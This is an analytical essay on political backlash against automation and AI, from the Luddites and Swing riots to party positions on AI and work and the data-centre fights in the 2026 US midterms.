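The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. They began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, when framework knitters broke the stocking frames of employers who had cut their pay. The stocking frame was already two centuries old, and the knitters objected mainly to low wages, untrained workers and the cheap stockings that employers made on wide frames. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, resisted displacement by destroying machines that did the same work. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

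Many of these workers had tried lawful means. The croppers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against one of the machines, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. After trials at a special court in York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men, three for murdering a mill owner and the others for crimes such as attacking a mill and stealing weapons. Parliament later reduced the penalty for frame-breaking to transportation for life, but restored the death penalty in 1817, after men had destroyed more than 50 lace machines in Loughborough the previous summer.

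Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a time, which fits the historian Eric Hobsbawm's description of machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". But the Luddites did not stop employers from using the machines. The owner of the Loughborough factory moved his business to Devon, and the croppers lost their trade within a generation.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers may have had more success against the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of labourers' winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest followed across 45 counties. They became known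 as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on threatening letters to farmers.

Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots by comparing 9,674 parishes. They located the machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and records in agricultural surveys. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without.

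This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on England's heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. Before 1830, those parishes had about as much unrest as others. The effect of a machine is then the difference in riots between parishes with no heavy soil and parishes with nothing else, divided by the difference in machines:

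Extra riots per machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

That number is too large to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 incidents. A direct comparison, with controls, gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine. Incomplete records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these appear in the advertisements. If eight in nine machines were missing from the records everywhere, the true difference in machines would be about 0.31 instead of 0.034, and the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine. The study is therefore better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many riots each machine caused.

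Labourers who could find other work seem to have rioted less. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers had grazed animals. These results are only suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller groups of parishes. They imply that displacement by AI would be more likely to cause unrest if it affected many occupations at once and left people with no other way to make a living.

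The government again used the army. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

Yet the riots may have slowed the spread of the machines. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working-paper version of the same study, reported in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting rates fell for decades in the affected areas. The main text of the published article does not repeat this, so the claim deserves less weight than the results on riots. Hobsbawm and George Rudé had reached a similar view in their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, which judged the farm labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. If they were right, harsh punishment of the rioters did not stop farmers from fearing another attack.

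### From riots to the Reform Act

The Swing riots also coincided with a campaign to reform Parliament. Few men could vote, and some tiny boroughs had two MPs while large industrial towns had none. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that supporters of reform won in the 1831 election, and concluded that seeing the violence first-hand led voters to choose reformers. Those reformers helped pass the Great Reform Act of 1832.

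The electorate was small and relatively privileged, so these voters were probably not acting out of sympathy with the labourers. One theory is that elites share power when they fear revolution if they refuse. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, summarises evidence for this from several countries. But fear was not the only influence, since Aidt and Franck found in another study of the Act, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, that reform also had some popular support.

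The labourers gained little from the Act. It gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law that made it harder for able-bodied people to get help outside a workhouse. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use unrest over jobs to win a ban on frontier AI, because frightened legislators may make concessions but still decide which ones to make and to whom.

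### A peaceful response to automation in the 1960s

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that computers and automatic machinery would cause mass unemployment. Congress responded in 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with members from business, unions and universities. Its 1966 report concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and attributed high unemployment mainly to weak demand. It nevertheless recommended compensating people rather than restricting technology, through a minimum income, public jobs for those who could not find other work, and two more years of free education. By then unemployment had fallen below 4%, so there was much less pressure to adopt these proposals, and Congress enacted little of them.

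Dockworkers on the Pacific coast won more through bargaining. In 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the shipping employers. The union gave up work rules that limited the use of machines and required extra men. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the new methods, and paid about $29 million over five and a half years into funds for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Casual workers did not get the same protection.

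The agreement sped up mechanisation and gave some of the proceeds to the workers whose jobs it threatened. The Luddites had no comparable way to bargain, since unions were illegal in Britain at the time. The dockworkers had won control over hiring after a violent strike in 1934, in which San Francisco police killed two people, and the employers knew that the union could close every port on the coast. Unions that strike over generative AI can rarely stop so much of an industry at once.

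### The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found him with kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. These allegations come from a press release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

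The reported motive was fear of human extinction rather than of job loss. According to court filings quoted in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), the accused man's writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college, and the reports do not suggest that he had lost a job to AI. Counting the attack as backlash against job losses would therefore be a mistake.

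His mental health may also have played a part. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have helped him.

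Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's house. TAG24's *Suspects arrested over shooting near Sam Altman's home days after Molotov cocktail attack* says they stopped their car outside and one of them fired through the window. But police booked them only for negligent discharge of a firearm and had not confirmed any connection to the fire, according to The Federal's *Gunfire near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. Some reports called this a second attack on Altman, but the charge does not allege an attack.

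US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the fire as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Several news reports left out that condition. US law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate federal offence, so the label mainly affects investigations and sentencing.

Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but urged people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with attempted murder*. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, condemned the violence. PauseAI said the accused had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, one of which PauseAI had flagged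 as ambiguous, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), and Discord banned him.

OpenAI had also faced peaceful protests. In *Sam Altman's house attacked again*, Jha mentions demonstrations over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense, and others over job losses, environmental damage and the speed of AI development.

### Does violence discredit peaceful campaigners?

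An attack can harm peaceful campaigners if people associate them with the attacker. Moreno-Gama's writings warned that AI could cause human extinction, as PauseAI does, and he had used the group's forum. People who first hear about extinction risk because of a firebombing may conclude that the idea is extremist. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer", a label that people also apply to researchers who have never supported violence. Legislators might then avoid meeting such researchers, and police might start to watch peaceful groups. Public debate could also move from the dangers of AI to law and order.

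Officials in England once punished peaceful people after a period of violence. In 1834, less than four years after the Swing riots, a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union. They had not rioted or broken machines. Their punishment caused large protests, and the government pardoned them in 1836.

The strongest statistical evidence that violence backfires comes from the American civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent Black-led protests moved towards the Democrats in presidential elections. He estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, whose candidate, Richard Nixon, campaigned on law and order. To isolate the effect of the violence, he used rainfall as an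 instrumental variable, since people riot less in the rain.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Aidt and Franck found that nearby riots helped reformers. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. In two experiments in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, which made the moderates seem more reasonable.

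These findings may not apply to the attack on Altman's home. The riots of 1830 and 1992 involved thousands of people with a widely shared grievance, and a government could hope to prevent further unrest by addressing it. One man with a firebomb does not pose the same threat of further unrest. Participants in the experiments were also told clearly which group had used which tactics, but news readers may not distinguish a campaign from someone who once posted on its forum. For both reasons, an isolated attack seems more likely to harm the campaign for a pause than to help it.

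The attack does not seem to have greatly reduced public support for safety rules. Mandatory safety standards were still popular in the AI Policy Institute's poll two months later, but the poll did not compare opinion before and after the attack. A campaign can also lose access to politicians without losing public support for its proposals.

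## How parties take up AI and work

Public anger about AI changes laws only when a party or movement turns it into a demand and persuades legislators to act. Worried voters seldom agree on a remedy, so politicians can choose one that suits the rest of their programme, as Trump did with trade in 2016. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group says it is worth watching whether a politician who campaigns on AI comes to dominate either American party in the same way.

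### Speeches in 33 parliaments

The broadest evidence on how parties treat AI and work comes from parliamentary debates. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample covers most of western Europe and includes the United States, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. They used the lower chamber of parliaments that have two.

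The researchers first searched the speeches for words connected with AI and automation, using long lists of terms because they could not recover a speech they missed at this stage. The search found 19,411 speeches. A Google language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work. For each speech, it recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker recommended. The model did not receive the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses.

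To check the model, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand. The model and the researcher agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. When labelling the responses that speeches recommended, the model scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and missing labels. It scored 0.83 against a second person's labels on a smaller set of speeches chosen to be difficult. These results are good enough to trust large differences between parties, but not small ones.

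Parliaments still spend little time on AI and work. In 2023, 1.06% of speeches mentioned AI or related technology, and 18.0% of those concerned work, so 0.19% of all speeches covered both. By early 2026 that share had tripled to 0.57% (1.70% × 33.8%), or about one speech in 175. The table shows what speakers wanted governments to do.

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Most common topic within it |
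|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%) |

Chueri and Törnberg found only 125 mentions of compensation, even though they counted shorter working hours and a basic income as well as ordinary benefits. Many political scientists had expected technological disruption to produce a debate about compensation, but Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have created a stable group of losers large enough to demand it.

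The figure for restriction overstates how much politicians want to protect jobs, because safeguards against displacement make up only 27.2% of that category, or about 6% of all the responses mentioned. The study also leaves out speeches on AI that are unrelated to work. It would not normally include a call to test frontier models for biological risks, so its figures cannot measure support for AI safety governance.

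### Left, right and radical right

To compare similar parties across countries, Chueri and Törnberg sorted them into seven families and used a statistical model of this form:

Log-odds that a speech contains a given view = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets the model add up separate influences. The model includes a country term because speakers in Spain, for example, present AI as a threat more often than speakers in Germany. Without that term, a party family with many speeches from Spain would look more worried than it is.

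| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Restriction and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80% to 86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |

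The percentages cover speeches that express a clear view, and they can add up to more than 100% because a speaker may mention both threat and opportunity. All party families talk about training at similar rates, but the little support for compensation comes almost entirely from the left. Social democrats who present AI as a threat generally propose regulation, but many others in their parties talk about modernisation and want faster adoption.

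Parties in government are more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour enablement, even after adjustment for party family, country and year. This gap is smaller than the one between left and right. It may exist because governments have to answer for economic growth and public services. A party that attacks AI in opposition could therefore become more cautious about restricting the technology once in government, although the study did not follow parties as they entered office.

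The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is the most surprising result, because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. These parties often talk about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, which are better arguments for investing in AI than for strengthening unions or limiting employers. They may also keep exposed workers' votes without talking about automation, if those workers support them mainly because of immigration or lost status. That could change if AI visibly displaces many people, because the radical right would then have voters who want protection that it, unlike the radical left, has no record of demanding.

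Individual speeches show disagreement within and between countries. In Canada in 2025, a member of the left-wing New Democratic Party argued that AI could replace workers and called for employment insurance and income support, while a Liberal linked public investment in AI to well-paid future jobs. In Australia in 2026, a member of the governing Labor Party called for tighter limits or safeguards because of the risks to employment or creative work. The Australian example shows that politicians in a governing party sometimes ask for restrictions, but a few speeches cannot show that voters in either country regard AI and jobs as a major issue.

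What politicians say in parliament may also differ from what governments do. Chueri and Törnberg chose countries with usable records, so the sample does not represent all legislatures. Their data end before the safety incidents of summer 2026. For the United States, they cover only the House of Representatives, which excludes Senators Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, two of the most prominent American critics of AI.

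### The Republican split

Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He has rejected a slowdown because he says it could help China. David Sacks, who advised him on AI, has argued that AI investment accounts for half of US economic growth and that slowing it could cause a recession.

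These are arguments about growth and national power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, addresses jobs more directly. In FOX Business' *Lawmakers debate AI’s impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*, he accepts that AI will displace workers but argues that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. He wants retraining and a safety net for people who "fall through the cracks". This is close to the conclusion of the 1966 automation commission. Obernolte co-chaired a task force that recommended retraining in December 2024, but Congress has enacted little of its report, much as it did with the commission's.

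Hawley, a senator from Missouri, doubts that workers will share in the gains from AI. Womenz Mag's *MAGA Allies warn Trump’s AI Expansion raises ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ fears* quotes him as saying "Silicon Valley will get rich from this" and reports that he worried about blue-collar workers in his state. In September 2026 he proposed making companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly, treating an agent like any other product. He told a Senate hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also opposes letting AI companies write their own rules or exempting them from competition law.

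Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist with a popular podcast, fears that AI will turn ordinary Americans into "digital serfs" of the technology companies, according to Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*. He has demanded a slowdown, though not a complete halt, to give the government time to regulate. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he suggests a regulator modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission. He also wants to cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. The expulsions could easily appeal to voters who wrongly blame foreign workers for jobs lost to software.

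More Republicans have since criticised the White House's approach, but mostly for reasons other than jobs. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the dangers of AI seriously after Trump called them a "hoax". In November, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to support a data-centre moratorium before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) links local opposition to data centres mainly to electricity bills, pollution and noise. Counting Republican critics would therefore exaggerate how much fear for jobs has divided the party.

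### The Democratic split

Progressive Democrats treat AI as a question of who owns it and who gains from it. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, says Americans are right to worry that AI will enrich a few billionaires and eliminate millions of jobs, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*AI 비판적 견해 강화하는 美 민주당*). Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed in June 2026 that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. He argued that the public should own part of AI because companies built it from people's writing, art and online posts. The stake could pay dividends to citizens and give the government enough votes to block harmful decisions.

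Trump said the same week that he would talk with AI companies about the government taking stakes in them, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He said the public could become "a partner" in the industry. A president who opposes restriction might therefore accept a form of compensation. But partial ownership would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth, which could make it less inclined to regulate them.

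Business-friendly Democrats worry about losing growth and investment. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania emphasises these benefits, and the head of technology policy at Third Way, a centrist think tank, regards much of the party's hostility to AI as a reflex. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has rejected a moratorium on data centres, according to Reporter.gr's *Λευκός Οίκος και Κογκρέσο σε ρήξη*. Progressives are also divided, between those who think good rules could spread AI's benefits and those who regard the technology as inherently exploitative, according to Jackson (2026) in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*.

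There was little room for compromise between these positions. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, published a draft bill with Obernolte that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. She said it would address threats to security, safety and the workforce without "smothering American innovation". A House Democratic commission on AI refused to support it, and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, opposed overriding state laws. By November, Trahan was reworking a later bill with Obernolte so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without him.

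Segye Ilbo reports that some observers compare the Democrats' argument over AI with their dispute over free trade in the 1990s. That precedent should worry the business-friendly wing, because the party lost many protectionist voters over NAFTA. This time, however, a Republican president is promoting the change, so the Democrats have less reason to fear that voters will blame them.

Several possible presidential candidates have tried to avoid choosing between growth and restriction by promising to compensate workers. Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, would tax leading AI companies to pay for retraining and higher unemployment benefits. Ruben Gallego, also an Arizona senator, would use an AI tax to fund public jobs for people in occupations affected by automation, according to Fakti.bg's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*. These plans suggest that compensation could become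 more prominent than it was in the parliamentary speeches.

### Leicht's prediction about the parties

Leicht expected the two parties to respond differently to AI job losses. In his essay *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, written soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, he argues that the losses will fall more heavily on Democratic voters. AI threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff, and young urban professionals tend to vote Democratic. Democrats would therefore have anxious voters demanding action, while Republicans could dismiss the losses as a problem for people in Democratic cities.

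He gave three further reasons why Democrats were more likely to turn against AI. Their economic populists already campaigned against large corporations. Republicans could not credibly attack a boom that their own president had promoted, and would risk losing technology donors if they tried. Republicans could also offer a more attractive message, that AI eliminates some office jobs but creates blue-collar work building data centres.

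Leicht did not conclude that Democratic anger would produce strong AI regulation. He thought Republicans would have good reason to resist the idea that job losses call for such regulation, and suggested offering them ways to move displaced workers into growing sectors instead. He thought Democrats risked looking out of touch if they offered their anxious voters no concrete measures against AI, though few such measures work. He advised people interested in AI policy to talk early to unions and to legislators from exposed districts.

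Leicht's description of who is exposed still fits the payroll data on young workers and the leftward lean that Jacobs found among threatened British office workers. But worry about AI does not closely follow exposure. In a poll reported by GZERO Media, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. That question was not specifically about jobs, and Bloom and Makridis found a small party gap in expected displacement. Leicht doubted that anxiety would match actual losses, which weakens the idea that Republican politicians can safely ignore the subject.

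The Republican response has been mixed. The White House has defended rapid development, as Leicht predicted, but Hawley and Bannon have attacked it on behalf of working people, including the blue-collar workers he thought AI would mostly spare. The promise of construction jobs has also been less useful than he expected. People in many places now complain about data centres, and Newsweek reports that residents want to hold companies to their promises of jobs.

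Democrats have become more critical of AI, but jobs have not been the main reason in Congress. In *Action, not vacation*, Stan (2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The Associated Press found that by December, after the party had won both chambers, the leading proposals covered safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Leicht was right to warn against relying on job fears to build support for strong regulation, but he did not foresee in his essay how much of that support would come from safety incidents.

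The new majority will still need Republican votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that Trump can veto bills until January 2029, most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. On jobs, senators from the two parties have found it easiest to agree on collecting better information. Warner and Hawley have proposed requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* describes a letter in which five Democrats and four Republicans, including both men, asked the government's statistical agencies to measure AI's effects on employment.

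## Data centres and the US midterm elections of 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which candidates from both parties criticised data centres. Some commentators called the election a referendum on AI. The results show strong opposition to nearby data centres, but it is much less clear that fear of job losses caused this opposition.

### What voters told the exit polls

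Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Exit polling also found that 57% of voters expected AI mostly to hurt society.

The poll's question about people's votes combined AI with data centres, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Voters could therefore give the same answer whether they feared job loss, a rogue AI system or a higher electricity bill. Some reports overlook this and attribute the whole 56% to data centres.

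The 56% of Americans who called AI a crucial issue could also call other issues crucial, so the figure does not mean that AI decided their votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of respondents to an October NBC poll named AI data centres as the single most important issue. Far more chose the cost of living. Nazzaro and Frazin likewise list the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' main concerns on election day.

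Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the 3% figure understates concern about data centres because voters' main worry is that they raise electricity prices. Some people who named the cost of living may have had data centres in mind, but if so, they were worried about bills, which makes it harder to read the election as a reaction to AI job losses.

### Ohio, Texas and Georgia

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after attacking him over data centres. The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Husted lost because he supported tax breaks for developers. The group has an interest in saying so, but earlier in the year the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns had also called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

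The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, changed his position on data centres during the campaign. In November 2025 he called Texas the epicentre of AI development, but by July 2026 he wanted to push back against data centres in residential areas, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). He halted new connections to the electricity grid in August. In September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the grid operator finished an audit. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed the audit as an attempt to save his job and promised a full moratorium. Hinojosa won, and exit polling in Texas found that voters opposed local data centres by 75% to 25%.

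Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship of Georgia for the Democrats after more than two decades of Republican control. Like Hinojosa, she had campaigned partly on a moratorium, according to a Reuters report cited by The Free Press Journal.

It is hard to know how many votes the issue changed in any of these races. The Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats, so many of their candidates would probably have done well without mentioning data centres. Most Republican voters also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy, and that calling it a data-centre election was "wish-casting".

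Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have used these advertisements more where they expected a difficult race.

The best evidence that the issue helped Democrats is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Opponents of local data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey cannot show which opinion came first. Some people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them.

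### The local ballot measures

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. They favoured restriction in 40 of the 41, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. The table groups the measures by type.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
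|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some data centres, such as large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Rezone land or otherwise help a project proceed | 6 | Failed |
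| Require extra review of some developments | 1 | Failed |

Only 20 of the 41 measures banned or halted construction, and nine had no legal force. The last row, for Harwood, North Dakota, is the one exception to the pattern. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) describes Harwood as a town that approved data centres, but the town's voters only rejected an additional review that would have covered data centres and other developments.

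News organisations published different totals. News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reported late on election night that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, with roughly a dozen still to report. That count came from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which has its own rule for which measures to include. Reason wrote the next day that opponents of data centres had won all but two contests. Ballotpedia's later total includes 13 defeats of measures that favoured data centres. Some reports wrongly described these defeats as voter-approved restrictions.

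The ban in Ohio and the moratorium in Maine that The Conversation also mentions were local measures, not statewide ones. Three places in Ohio banned data centres completely, and three in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Such measures usually reach the ballot where people have already organised around a project, so the 40 wins out of 41 can't be generalised to all American towns. Still, they show that opponents can turn their anger into local law much faster than people worried about their jobs have been able to.

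### How much of this was about jobs

The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, which gives a better idea of their reasons than a list of options would. Overall, 65% opposed data centres in their community, including 52% of Republicans. The authors reported four groups of reasons:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
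| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Job loss does not appear as a separate reason. People who feared it may be among the 13% who distrusted AI, although the respondent quoted from this group wanted AI to be better regulated and "proven safe". Even if all of the 13% were thinking about jobs, more than twice as many people mentioned the environment. At least a third of respondents fall outside the four groups, and some of them may also have mentioned jobs.

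Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI, losing their jobs, losing their livelihoods", as well as higher energy prices. This is plausible because a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and a town council can block it. Workers who expect software to replace them have no comparable way to block the software.

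CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But "harm" could mean lost jobs, misinformation or catastrophe. The influence may also run the other way, if people who resent a nearby construction site come to dislike AI.

CBS News found majorities against new data centres in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined. This suggests that fear of losing work to AI is not the main cause, since opposition should then be concentrated among people whose jobs are exposed to AI, many of whom work in city offices. People who are not worried about their jobs can still object to noise or higher electricity bills.

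Some people complain that data centres provide too few jobs. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle representatives say the large AI campus in Abilene, Texas, will bring 1,000 long-term jobs, whereas the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. Residents who feel cheated by this may want the company to hire more people or pay more tax, whether or not they believe that AI will displace workers.

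Steinhauser is probably right about some voters, but nobody has measured how many. The reasons people gave suggest that most of the opposition was local and that fear for jobs added to it. Politicians may still present it as a revolt against job losses. According to a column in The Signal, a Californian newspaper, Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements that called Republicans too accommodating to AI companies. The column attributes the spending to public concern about jobs as well as water and electricity.

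### What a moratorium does to frontier AI

Most data-centre moratoria stop only projects that still need approval, so companies can finish the data centres they are already building. *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, by Zeitlin, cites an estimate by the consultancy Modo Energy that Texas has 25 gigawatts (GW) of projects under construction, 4.6 GW with permits and 90 GW at earlier stages. A ban on new permits would affect only the projects at earlier stages. Developers will probably never build much of that capacity anyway, since many have applied for grid connections they may not need.

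A company that cannot build in Texas might build in another state. The effect on the country's total capacity then depends on how much moves:

National reduction = Texas's share of capacity × share of that capacity blocked × (1 − share of blocked capacity that moves to other states)

GLJ Research, cited by Reuters, estimates that Texas has roughly a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030. If a moratorium blocked all of Texas's share and 80% of it moved elsewhere in the country, national capacity would fall by 0.25 × 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 5%. The table also shows the result if the moratorium blocked half.

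| Share of blocked capacity that moves to other states | National reduction if all Texas capacity is blocked | If half is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.5% |

Even these figures are probably too high, because a moratorium would eventually end and much of the blocked capacity would arrive late. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that US companies will add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030. Rystad expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 GW. If the pauses lasted another year, the US would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a gap that developers would close in about three months at the forecast pace of about 30 GW a year. Rystad expects slow construction to delay far more capacity than the pauses.

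The delay could be longer for an individual company. Developers train the largest models at a small number of very large sites, several of them in Texas. A company that planned to train its next model at an unapproved site might have to wait, move, or use more of its existing computers for training and offer less computing power to customers. National capacity is therefore an imperfect guide to how quickly frontier AI will advance.

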